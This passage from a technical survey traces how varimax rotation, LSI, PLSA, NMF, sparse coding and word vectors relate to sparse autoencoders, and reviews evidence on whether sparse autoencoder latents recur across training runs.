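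The way the data is prepared can cause a similar error. In the sport and law example, suppose an analyst rescales the SVD's factors to equal length without first subtracting averages. Varimax then gives a document about sport alone a weight on law that is about −0.1 times its weight on sport. Subtracting averages prevents this error when topics are independent, but causes it when each document has exactly one topic, and in that case Rohe and Zeng advise against it. They have no simple remedy for data with some factors of each kind.

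### When varimax fails

The theorem also assumes that the computer finds the best rotation. In *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, Bing, He and colleagues (2023) pointed out that varimax can have many local optima, where every small turn lowers the score but a distant rotation would raise it. They knew of no existing varimax algorithm guaranteed to avoid them. They proposed finding one axis at a time and proved that, from suitable starting points, this recovers the true axes with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. Their proof still requires independent, leptokurtic factors and no more factors than dimensions.

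The rotation with the highest varimax score can still be wrong if there are too few items. Han and Zhang proved that with k factors, varimax needs at least on the order of k² items, and that this is nearly enough if the kurtosis κ is well above 3. With fewer items, pointing axes at individual items can raise the score. An item with k factors of variance 1 has a squared length of about k, so an axis pointing straight at it adds a fourth power of about k² to the score. Doing this for k/2 items adds about k³/2. For n items, the true axes score only about (κ − 3)nk more than unrelated ones, which is a smaller gain unless n is well above k²/(κ − 3).

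This matters for LSI because two of its collections had fewer documents than k². Landauer and Dumais had 30,473 encyclopedia articles and used 300 dimensions, which makes k² 90,000. The MED collection had 1,033 abstracts and 100 factors, which makes k² 10,000. These comparisons are rough because Han and Zhang's result leaves out a constant. Still, if LSI's inventors had rotated their factors with varimax, they might well have found axes that fitted a few particular documents instead of the collection's subjects.

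Low kurtosis makes the weights of a factorisation harder to estimate even without noise. Pensky (2023), in *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, simulated tables with two factors and measured how far the estimated weights were from the true ones. With a kurtosis of 9 and no noise, the average error fell from 0.17 to 0.08 as the number of rows grew from 100 to 500. With a kurtosis of 3.25 and no noise, it fell only from 0.34 to 0.30. With a kurtosis of 9 and a lot of noise, it fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Extra rows therefore helped much more when the data were noisy than when the factors were nearly Gaussian.

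Sparsity can also be measured in other ways. Chen and Xu (2023), in *Discussion*, compared varimax with a rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute weights. In simulations with five factors, this L1 rotation was more accurate when half of the true weights were zero, and varimax was more accurate when none were zero but some were very large. The two methods favour somewhat different solutions because varimax's fourth powers mostly reward large weights, while the L1 sum penalises small ones that could be zero.

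### From rotation to sparse autoencoders

The L1 rotation uses the same quantity as the penalty in the original SAE. In the sport and law example, the absolute weights add up to 100 along the topics and 127 along the SVD's axes. An SAE's L1 penalty would therefore favour the topics, although both sets of axes rebuild the documents perfectly.

Squared error alone doesn't determine the axes of either LSI or an SAE, but the rest of an SAE's design can. If an SAE reconstructs an activation as W_dec z, then (W_dec R)(R′z) gives the same reconstruction for any orthogonal matrix R. But the rotated code R′z will usually have a nonzero value for almost every latent, and many of the values will be negative. A ReLU can't output negative values, and TopK allows only k latents to be active, so an SAE that uses either usually can't produce the rotated code.

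The strongest reason to think that SAEs can escape LSI's ambiguity is that sparsity can in principle determine the axes. If language models represent many independent features that are each usually absent, an SAE relies on the right kind of evidence. But each part of that condition is an assumption about the language model, and there is also an important mismatch between the varimax theorems and SAEs.

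The first assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, that activations are sums of fixed directions. The second is that the features themselves are sparse. An SAE's own codes can't establish this, because training forces them to be sparse. With about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80, the average latent is off 99.5% of the time, far beyond Rohe and Zeng's threshold. But a TopK autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise would also have exactly k active latents per input, and those latents would correspond to nothing. Thurstone's plots were a better check in this respect, because the streaks had to be there before he rotated the axes.

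Independence is probably the assumption least likely to hold, because many features of language are special cases of more general ones. This can cause absorption, in which the sparsity penalty puts the axes in the wrong place, so a stronger penalty would not help.

Rohe and Zeng, and Bing and colleagues, allow at most as many factors as dimensions, so PCA can find the space the factors span and a rotation can then find the factors within it. But an SAE's dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than dimensions, so no rotation of the principal components could produce all its directions. It is a separate mathematical question whether sparsity still determines the directions of such a dictionary, and experiments are needed to test whether training finds the same ones each time.

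## From word counts to sparse codes: the methods in between

Between LSI and SAEs, researchers kept the same kind of factorisation but replaced the SVD's orthogonality constraint with others. Some methods required the factors to be probabilities, some ruled out negative numbers, and some favoured codes with only a few large weights.

### Factors as word distributions

Hofmann (2013), in *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis*, a paper first published in 1999, turned LSA's factors into probability distributions. In his method, known as PLSA, each factor z gives every word a probability, and these add up to 1. The probability that a word picked at random from the collection is word w in document d is

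$$P(d,w)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(d\mid z)\,P(w\mid z)$$

This is a product of three matrices, like TSD′. The word probabilities replace T, the document probabilities replace D, and the overall probability of each factor replaces its singular value. None of the numbers can be negative, and the factors need not be at right angles.

Hofmann also replaced squared error with likelihood, choosing the probabilities that made the observed words as likely as possible. He used an algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates two steps. The expectation step divides the credit for each word in each document among the factors, in proportion to P(z)P(d|z)P(w|z). Suppose a document takes half its words from a factor for medical images and half from one for speech, and "segment" has a probability of 0.06 in the first and 0.02 in the second. The image factor gets 75% of the credit for "segment"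 in that document. The maximisation step adds up the credits over the whole collection and recalculates the probabilities from the totals. EM stops at a local optimum, so its result can depend on the starting values, unlike an SVD's.

To reduce overfitting, Hofmann raised the products in the expectation step to a power below 1, which divides the credit more evenly among the factors. A power of 0.5 would cut the image factor's share from 75% to 63%. He lowered the power until predictions on held-out data stopped improving.

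He fitted 128 factors to 1,568 abstracts about clustering. "Segment" was common in two of the factors, one with words such as "texture" and "tissue" and the other with words such as "speaker" and "speech". In an abstract about medical images, the probability that "segment" came from the image factor was 95%. In one about identifying speakers, the probability that it came from the speech factor was 87%. LSI would have given the word a single position, averaged over both uses.

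For retrieval, Hofmann compared documents and queries by their weights on the factors. The table shows average precision, in percent, on four standard collections. The last column averages the scores of five PLSA models with 32 to 128 factors.

| Collection | Word matching | LSI | PLSA | Five PLSA models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MED (medicine) | 44.3 | 51.7 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| CRAN (aeronautics) | 29.9 | 28.7 | 35.1 | 37.5 |
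| CACM (computing) | 17.9 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 26.8 |
| CISI (information science) | 12.7 | 12.8 | 18.8 | 20.1 |

PLSA beat LSI by a wide margin on all four test collections, including three where LSI gave little or no improvement over word matching. The comparison probably overstates PLSA's advantage somewhat, because Hofmann used unweighted counts. LSI's gain over word matching on MED was 17% here, compared with about 30% with weighted counts in Dumais's review. But PLSA's gain on MED was 44%, so better weighting alone would probably not have closed the gap. Hofmann also combined both methods with word matching, set the mixing weight by hand, and reported each method's results at its best number of factors.

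Hofmann wrote that LSA's directions had "no obvious interpretation", while PLSA's were word distributions. That gives PLSA a modest advantage. A word distribution can still mix two unrelated subjects, so a factor won't necessarily match a subject anyone would recognise.

PLSA fits a separate set of weights to every document, so the number of parameters grows with the collection. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) instead treats each document's topic shares as a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. For each word in the document, the model draws a topic according to these shares and then a word from that topic. If the Dirichlet parameter α is 1 for every topic, all mixtures of topics are equally likely. If all the values are well below 1, most documents have only one or a few substantial topics. LDA can therefore favour nearly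 sparse codes through its prior distribution, whereas an SAE uses a penalty or a limit.

### Ruling out negative numbers

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table X by a product WH in which no entry is negative. If the columns of X are documents, the columns of W are directions over the words and H holds the weights. Friedrich (2019), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, gives the standard update rules for squared error:

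$$W\leftarrow W\circ\frac{XH'}{WHH'},\qquad H\leftarrow H\circ\frac{W'X}{W'WH}$$

The multiplication ∘ and the division work entry by entry. If X, W and H are the single numbers 6, 1 and 2, then WH is 2, which is smaller than X. The first rule multiplies W by (6 × 2)/(1 × 2 × 2) = 3, and WH becomes 6. Multiplying by a ratio of non-negative numbers never makes an entry negative.

Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, proved that the error never rises under these rules. They also gave rules for a second measure of error, a generalised version of the one that Hofmann's PLSA minimises, so PLSA and NMF are closely related. However, Friedrich notes that the rules converge slowly and can get stuck, because an entry that reaches zero stays at zero.

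Lee and Seung had made NMF famous a year earlier by claiming that it learns the parts of objects. Their main example was 2,429 small photographs of faces. PCA describes these with distorted whole faces, whose positive and negative regions partly cancel. NMF's directions look more like eyes, noses and lips, because NMF can only add, and a direction containing a whole face would be of little use for building a different face.

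The toy table of sea words and tree words shows how non-negativity can settle the choice of axes. Its first document contains only "ocean" and "ship". A direction that also included "tree" could not help rebuild this document, because nothing could subtract the unwanted "tree". So one direction must contain only sea words, and by the same argument the other must contain only tree words. The hand-picked pair is therefore the only pair of non-negative directions that fits the table exactly, apart from order and scale.

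But that depends on having documents about only one subject. Suppose the collection had just two documents, with counts (6, 3, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 3, 3). The hand-picked directions would still fit exactly, but so would the two documents themselves and many pairs of directions in between. Donoho and Stodden showed in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that more than one set of directions always fits when every entry in the data is greater than zero, because the directions can then be moved inwards without making any weight negative.

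They also proved that three conditions together are enough to make the answer unique. They stated these for images of an object whose parts can each take several positions:

- Every image is a sum of non-negative parts with non-negative weights.
- Each part in each position has a pixel of its own, which no other part or position uses.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

To test this, Donoho and Stodden drew 256 stick figures, each with a torso and four limbs, covering every combination of four positions per limb. Lee and Seung's program recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso breaks the rules because it is in every image. Each figure's left arm is in exactly one position, so attaching the torso to all four left-arm positions rebuilds every image perfectly. Attaching fainter copies of the torso to several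 limbs works just as well.

Unlike the varimax theorem, these conditions don't require all the factors to be independent. The positions of a single limb, for example, are strongly dependent, because a limb can't be in two positions at once. But the conditions are demanding for text, because every topic would need a word that no other topic used, and the collection would need documents with every combination of topics. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a real collection that doesn't meet them might still have a unique factorisation, but non-negativity alone doesn't guarantee one.

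### Sparse coding

Neuroscientists arrived at the SAE's combination of constraints while studying vision. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described small patches of photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. If x is a patch, φᵢ a pattern and aᵢ its weight, they minimised

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_i a_i\varphi_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

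where σ is a scaling constant and S is a cost that favours a few large weights over many small ones. One choice was S(x) = log(1 + x²). With λ and σ both 1, the weights (1, 0) cost 0.69 and the weights (0.71, 0.71) cost 0.81, although their squares have the same sum. Another choice was the absolute value |x|, which makes the second term an L1 penalty. The result is then the original SAE loss, except that the weights can be negative and there is no encoder.

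The patterns don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the data has dimensions. But the weights are harder to find when patterns overlap. Suppose one pattern is (1, 0), another is (0.6, 0.8), and the patch is exactly the second pattern. Multiplying the patch by each pattern gives scores of 0.6 and 1, so the first pattern seems to be present when it is not. Olshausen and Field therefore adjusted the weights repeatedly for each patch, subtracting from each pattern's score the part due to its overlap with other active patterns. In this example, the weights settle at 0 and 1 if we ignore the small effect of the sparseness cost. After finding the weights, the program changed the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. An SAE replaces the repeated adjustment with one pass through its encoder.

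On artificial images built from known sparse patterns, the method recovered the patterns, even when they overlapped. On photographs of natural scenes, most of the learned patterns were short edges at particular places and angles, similar to what simple cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to. The principal components of such photographs are not localised, and most look nothing like what these cells respond to.

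The main experiment produced 192 patterns for patches of 16 × 16 pixels, fewer than the 256 pixels in each patch. The sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), focused on the overcomplete case, in which there are more patterns than pixels.

A 1996 measurement by Olshausen and Field shows how much of a code's sparseness can come from the method itself. The weights on the learned patterns had a kurtosis, a measure of sparseness, of 20, but the weights on random patterns, before any training, already had a kurtosis of 7. Only the rise from 7 to 20 is evidence that the learned patterns suited the photographs.

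### Word vectors are a factorisation too

By the 2010s, many language researchers had replaced LSA with word vectors trained by small neural networks. The best-known program, word2vec, gives each word a vector w and each neighbouring word, or context, a vector c. Its most popular training method collects real pairs of neighbouring words from a text. For each real pair, it makes k false ones by combining the word with randomly chosen contexts, favouring common words. It then adjusts the vectors so that 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)) estimates the probability that a pair is real.

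Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this does. (This is Omer Levy, not the Levy who worked with Bullinaria.) Write #(w, c) for the number of times a pair really occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the number of pairs containing each word, and |D| for the number of real pairs. The expected number of false copies is k#(w)#(c)/|D|. The best estimate of the odds that a pair is real is the number of real copies divided by the number of false ones. In the formula for the probability, the odds equal e^(w·c), so

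$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, which measures how much more often the words occur together than chance predicts. If a pair occurs 80 times where chance predicts 10, and k is 5, the dot product should be log 8 − log 5, or about 0.47. Training word2vec therefore amounts to factoring a large table of PMI values, shifted by a constant, without building the table. Bullinaria and Levy had built their word vectors from the same measure.

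The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to rebuild the whole table. With fewer dimensions, word2vec makes smaller errors on frequent pairs than on rare ones, while an SVD gives errors in every cell equal weight. In tests on Wikipedia, SVD vectors measured word similarity slightly better than word2vec's, but on analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec got 63% right and SVD 45%. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec did better on analogies because of its weighting, since these analogies depend on very common words such as "the" and "had".

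The training depends only on dot products, so rotating all the word and context vectors together doesn't affect it. The individual coordinates of a word vector therefore mean no more than LSI's unrotated factors do.

### Splitting a word into its senses

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li et al., 2016) applied sparse coding to word vectors. It showed that word2vec and similar methods average a word's senses into one vector, as LSI does, and that sparse coding can recover the separate senses from that vector.

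Under their model of how text is produced, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average of its contexts. If "bank" refers to money in 80% of its uses and to rivers in 20%, the average over all its contexts is 0.8 times the money average plus 0.2 times the river average. The vectors therefore combine in the same way:

$$v_{\text{bank}}\approx 0.8\,v_{\text{money}}+0.2\,v_{\text{river}}$$

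To test this, they chose pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors on the altered text. With ten pairs, the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which made up about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still about 0.75.

The equation alone doesn't determine the senses, because any vector can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all words share about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and allowing each word at most five. This dictionary of directions was overcomplete, since the vectors had only 300 dimensions. Sharing is essential because it keeps directions from being fitted to a single word. An atom for clothing, for example, has to help reconstruct "shoe" and "jacket" as well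 as "tie".

For "tie", the words near the five atoms were about clothes, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. For "spring", they were about the start of a period, car suspension, flowers, streams and climate. Opera singers have little to do with ties, and Arora and colleagues say the last atom or two is often wrong. Allowing more than five atoms mostly added noise. Arora and colleagues settled on about 2,000 atoms because runs from different random starts then had a large share of their atoms in common. They removed about 100 that seemed meaningless.

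They also devised a test, called a police lineup, that both people and programs could take. It used 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses from WordNet, a dictionary database. Eight related words represented each sense, such as "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark" for one sense of "bat". Each question gave a word and 20 senses, and the task was to pick out the word's true senses from those of other words. When the program chose four senses per word, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Random guesses would be right about 18% of the time. The program did about as well as graduate students who had used English for 7 to 10 years but were not native speakers.

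On a standard test of grouping passages by the sense of a word, the method did about as well as the best earlier methods. The lineup result is more impressive, but it depended on more than the atoms. Because there are far more word senses than atoms, the program also compared each candidate sense with the word's original, unsplit vector. The method is probably also weak on rare senses, since a sense that accounts for 5% of a word's uses contributes only 5% of the average, which noise can easily hide.

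Sparse coding of word vectors gave one word several points in the space, which LSI's inventors had wanted but not managed to do. It also worked almost the same way as a TopK autoencoder, with an overcomplete dictionary and a fixed limit on the number of active directions. But a word vector is a sum of senses because training averages over many sentences, and usually only one sense applies in each. An activation comes from one token in one sentence, so it would be a sum only if several features were present at once. The success with word senses therefore shows that sparse coding can separate a sum of meanings, but it is not evidence that activations are such sums.

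### From a topic model to the SAE loss

Girrbach and Akata's derivation of the SAE's loss starts from a relative of LDA. Their model describes an embedding, which is a single vector for a whole document or image, and has the following steps:

1. Draw the document's topic shares θ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw a number of contributions. For each one, choose a topic according to the shares and add a small positive amount of that topic's direction.
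3. Add Gaussian noise with variance σ².

In the derivation, Girrbach and Akata let the number of contributions grow while each one shrinks, so that their expected total stays finite. The total strength s then follows a gamma distribution with a shape parameter κ and a rate parameter β. If κ is large, the topics' actual shares of the total are close to θ. The strength of topic k is then aₖ = sθₖ, and the embedding D is Wa plus noise, where the columns of W are the topic directions. The most probable values of s and θ for a given D minimise

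$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D-Wa\rVert^2+\beta s+(1-\kappa)\log s+\sum_k(1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

If κ and every αₖ are 1, the last two terms vanish. Since the topic shares add up to 1, s is the sum of the strengths, so βs is an L1 penalty. Multiplying everything by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β, so the penalty should be heavier when the data are noisier.

The derivation has a gap: κ must be large at one step and equal to 1 at another. Suppose a document is half about each of two topics. The standard deviation of a topic's actual share is then 0.5/√(κ + 1). This is 0.05 when κ = 99, so the actual shares are close to one half, but 0.35 when κ = 1, so most such documents would be dominated by one topic. With κ = 99, however, the extra term −98 log s remains, and the penalty no longer favours small totals. Starting from the simplified model D = Wa + noise with κ = 1 avoids the conflict,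 but the L1 penalty is then partly an assumption instead of a consequence of adding up many small contributions.

The link is looser still for TopK autoencoders. In the corresponding topic model, a topic can be entirely absent, but finding the most probable set of topics would require searching a huge number of combinations. Girrbach and Akata approximate this search by setting a fixed limit on the number of active topics.

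Their experiments give better support for treating SAEs as topic models. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on document embeddings, estimated a word distribution for each latent, and merged similar latents into between 50 and 500 topics. They compared the results with eight neural topic models on five text collections. In one test, a language model was given five words from one topic and a sixth from another, and had to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the model succeeded 54% of the time on the SAE method's topics and 45% on the best rival's. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. The SAE topics ranked second for how much they differed from one another. On images, the SAE method was barely ahead with 50 topics (42.6% against 42.3%) but clearly ahead with 500.

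These scores are for merged groups of latents, so they give little evidence of whether a typical single latent is coherent. They show that an SAE's latents can be merged into good topics, and that users can change the number of topics without retraining the SAE.

### Does it follow that latents can't steer a model?

Girrbach and Akata's conclusion that latents are themes rather than "steerable directions" does not follow from their derivation.

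The SAE loss can also be derived without documents or topics. Olshausen and Field pointed out that a sparseness cost can be read as the negative logarithm of a prior probability if the weights are independent. For non-negative weights, an L1 penalty corresponds to an exponential distribution for each one, which gives the SAE loss. The weights could stand for edges in a photograph or steps in a computation, and we can't determine which from the loss alone.

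A latent can be both a theme and a control. In Girrbach and Akata's model, adding more of a topic's direction to an embedding gives one that could have come from a document with more of that topic. If a language model's activations worked this way, and its later layers used them accordingly, turning up a latent would be a sensible way to make the model write more about the topic. Neither the SAE's loss nor the topic model includes those later layers, so neither can establish whether they do this. The experiments don't test it either, since they sort documents and images by theme and never change an activation to see what a model does next.

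Girrbach and Akata were partly trying to explain why SAEs had done badly in steering tests, but there are simpler explanations. *Position* suggests that prompting is hard to beat because developers train language models to follow instructions, and cites newer work in which SAEs compare better with other methods.

A weaker version of their conclusion holds. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it doesn't reward latents for having predictable effects on the model's output. Finding out that a latent can be used to control the output therefore requires running the model, and the finding is specific to that latent and that model.

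## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

An SVD of the same table gives the same factors every time, but two training runs of a sparse autoencoder on the same activations may learn different latents, because each run starts from random numbers and can settle in any of many local optima. If they do, the data and the method don't determine the latents, and a label may describe a latent that appeared only because of one run's starting values.

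### Comparing two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run has no connection with latent 12 in another. To compare two runs, researchers pair up the latents, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They can match each latent to the closest one in the other run, even if several latents share the same match. Or they can use the Hungarian algorithm, which matches latents one to one and maximizes the average similarity.

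Closest matching and the Hungarian algorithm can disagree. Suppose latents A and B in the first run have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent C in the second run, and 0.3 and 0.1 with latent D. Closest matching pairs both A and B with C. The Hungarian algorithm pairs B with C and A with D, because those cosines add up to 1.1 and the alternative adds up to 1.0. This difference seems to matter little in real dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two methods gave almost identical sets of matched latents.

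Researchers then either average the cosines or count how many pass a threshold, usually 0.7. That threshold corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, much smaller than expected by chance, since random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked the threshold by rotating one of two dictionaries at random. The rotation keeps the angles within that dictionary but destroys any real correspondence with the other one, and no pair then reached 0.7. Without the rotation, latents that matched across runs were also active on mostly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

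### Thirty per cent or eighty?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a strict test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counting a latent as shared only if Hungarian matching paired its encoder and decoder directions with those of the same latent in the other SAE, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

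Adding more runs reduced the share of latents without a match only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. TopK autoencoders had less overlap between runs than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

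*Position* reports nearly the opposite. For TopK autoencoders, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. For ReLU autoencoders it was only 0.47 and 0.57.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing an average cosine with a share of latents. If 42% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.3, the average would be 0.57. That doesn't explain all of it, because about 83% of the TopK pairs on Pythia had a cosine above 0.58, so most of those latents did recur. The SAEs in *Position* also had half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose's and were trained on activations from a different part of the model. *Position* tried values of k from 20 to 640 and reported the one with the highest consistency, which on Pythia was 20.

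Dead latents, which are almost never active, probably explain much of the reversal between ReLU and TopK. The ReLU autoencoders in *Position* had many of them. Training does little to push a dead latent in any particular direction, so it will rarely resemble the latent it is matched with in another run, and this lowers the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives dead latents, and ReLU autoencoders were then the most stable kind they tested.

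Changing k can greatly affect how many latents recur across runs. Lim and colleagues trained three TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents at each of three values of k on activations from Pythia-70M, which have 512 dimensions. The share of latents that recurred in all three runs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and only 3% at k = 256. Nearly four-fifths of the latents at k = 256 were active too rarely to study, but even among the rest, only about 16% recurred.

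Quoting one figure for the stability of SAEs therefore makes little sense. The figures may also somewhat overstate stability where the runs saw the same text in the same order, as in Paulo and Belrose's, Gerasimov's and Lim's experiments. Lim and colleagues think a shared order makes latents easier to match.

### Which latents recur

Common latents recur more reliably than rare ones. In *Position*'s Pythia-160M experiment, latents active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those active on more than about 27,000 per million. Most latents were between these frequencies and averaged over 0.8.

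Simulations with artificial data suggest why different runs agree more on common features than on rare ones. When an SAE had too few latents for all the features, it gave common groups of features more than their proportional share. A group twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many latents. The SAE therefore had enough latents to represent common features clearly, but it had to combine or ignore rare ones, and how it did so could vary between runs. This is a problem for anyone looking for a rare but important feature, such as one for a dangerous behaviour that the model seldom shows.

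Frequency is still a weak guide to whether a particular latent will recur. Given one stable and one unstable latent from the same run, Lim and colleagues could pick out the stable one from frequency alone about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A classifier that used six measurements from a single run raised this to 87%. The most useful measurement was crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents recurred more often, which was the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had thought that every run would find the isolated directions but divide up the crowded regions differently.

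### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent would reappear. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%.

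The researchers set randomly chosen groups of latents to zero to find out which ones mattered. Stable latents are active more than twice as often as unstable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction far more, and it also damaged GPT-2's predictions more when the researchers put the reconstruction back into the model. Most of what the SAE captures is therefore in latents that other runs also find. The unstable latents more often responded to bits of spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, and the stable ones to phrases such as "no longer".

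More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference:

| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

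The ReLU SAEs were the most stable and had the worst reconstruction. Among the TopK SAEs, a higher k improved reconstruction and reduced stability. Someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would therefore tend to choose a less reproducible one.

The most informative control used SAEs trained on the activations of a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. These SAEs had few stable latents, although many latents still received plausible labels. Stability is better evidence of real structure than sparse codes are, since it mostly disappeared without a trained model.

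### A subspace that comes back

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in another run, but the subspace they spanned did reappear, so they were not random leftovers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of a second run almost as well as the second run's own main directions did.

Two runs can learn different latents that describe the same plane. If one run learns three directions 120 degrees apart in the plane, it can rebuild any point there from at most two of them with non-negative weights. Turning all three by 60 degrees gives another set that works just as well, but each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old ones. If the other run learns this second set, no latents would count as shared under the usual threshold.

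Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this on artificial data made from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but the researchers don't claim it produces all of those in GPT-2.

LSI also had a fixed subspace whose axes could move, and its users avoided the problem by comparing whole codes. A similar approach might work for an SAE's unstable latents. One could measure how much of an activation lies in their shared subspace, or compare two activations within it, without naming any axis.

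The parallel has limits. All of LSI's axes can move, but about half the latents in the GPT-2 SAEs kept their directions in nearly every run, so sparsity does fix many of the axes. The unstable subspace is also large, with an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 in a 768-dimensional activation space (59% to 65%). Two subspaces that size will overlap substantially by chance. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run did almost as well on another, which is better evidence that they occupy a specific region.

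Lim's result on crowding is somewhat surprising if this account is right, since one might expect interchangeable axes to be crowded together. The two are compatible, because hundreds of directions can share a 450-dimensional subspace without any two being close. But the result suggests that the small plane in the artificial data is a poor guide to where unstable latents lie in a real model.

### Can sparsity determine an overcomplete dictionary?

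*Position* uses a theorem that, unlike the varimax ones, covers overcomplete dictionaries. The theorem assumes the spark condition, under which no two different codes with at most k active latents give the same reconstruction. If two dictionaries meet this condition, and both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of data using at most k directions for each data point, they are the same apart from order and scale. An overcomplete dictionary can therefore be identifiable in principle.

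The spark condition can hold only if 2k is no larger than the number of dimensions, because two codes may together use 2k directions, all of which must be linearly independent. With 512 dimensions, k can be at most 256. Lim and colleagues found almost no stable latents at this setting, perhaps partly because k was at its limit.

SAEs don't rebuild activations exactly, and it is hard to know whether the data are varied enough. The theorem guarantees a unique answer from a suitable set of

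$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples, where m is the number of latents. For 16,384 latents and a k of 20, this is about 10¹³³. In practice far fewer can be enough. For an artificial dictionary of 16 directions with k = 3, the formula gives about 940,000, but the TopK autoencoders in *Position* recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97 from 50,000 examples.

That experiment gave the SAE as many latents as there were true features. In another, with 160 latents for 80 features, the SAE's best matches to the true directions had an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The surplus latents had nothing definite to represent, so they differed from run to run. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so low agreement between two runs could mean that the SAE has too many or too few latents,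 but it doesn't mean that none of them are right.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Two runs could even learn identical dictionaries and still encode the same activation differently. For example, a dictionary might contain four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), and the two diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The point (3, 1) is 3 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, but it is also 2.83 times the first diagonal plus 1.41 times the second diagonal. Both codes are exact and have two active latents, but they share none of them.

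*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced with another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents for some inputs. This matters because people usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The classical way to exclude such cases is the restricted isometry property. It requires every sparse code to have nearly the same length as its reconstruction:

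$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\,z\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Any small group of directions that might be active together must be almost at right angles to one another. The four directions above are far from meeting this condition. Subtracting one code for (3, 1) from the other leaves a vector of weights with a length of 4.5 that reconstructs to zero.

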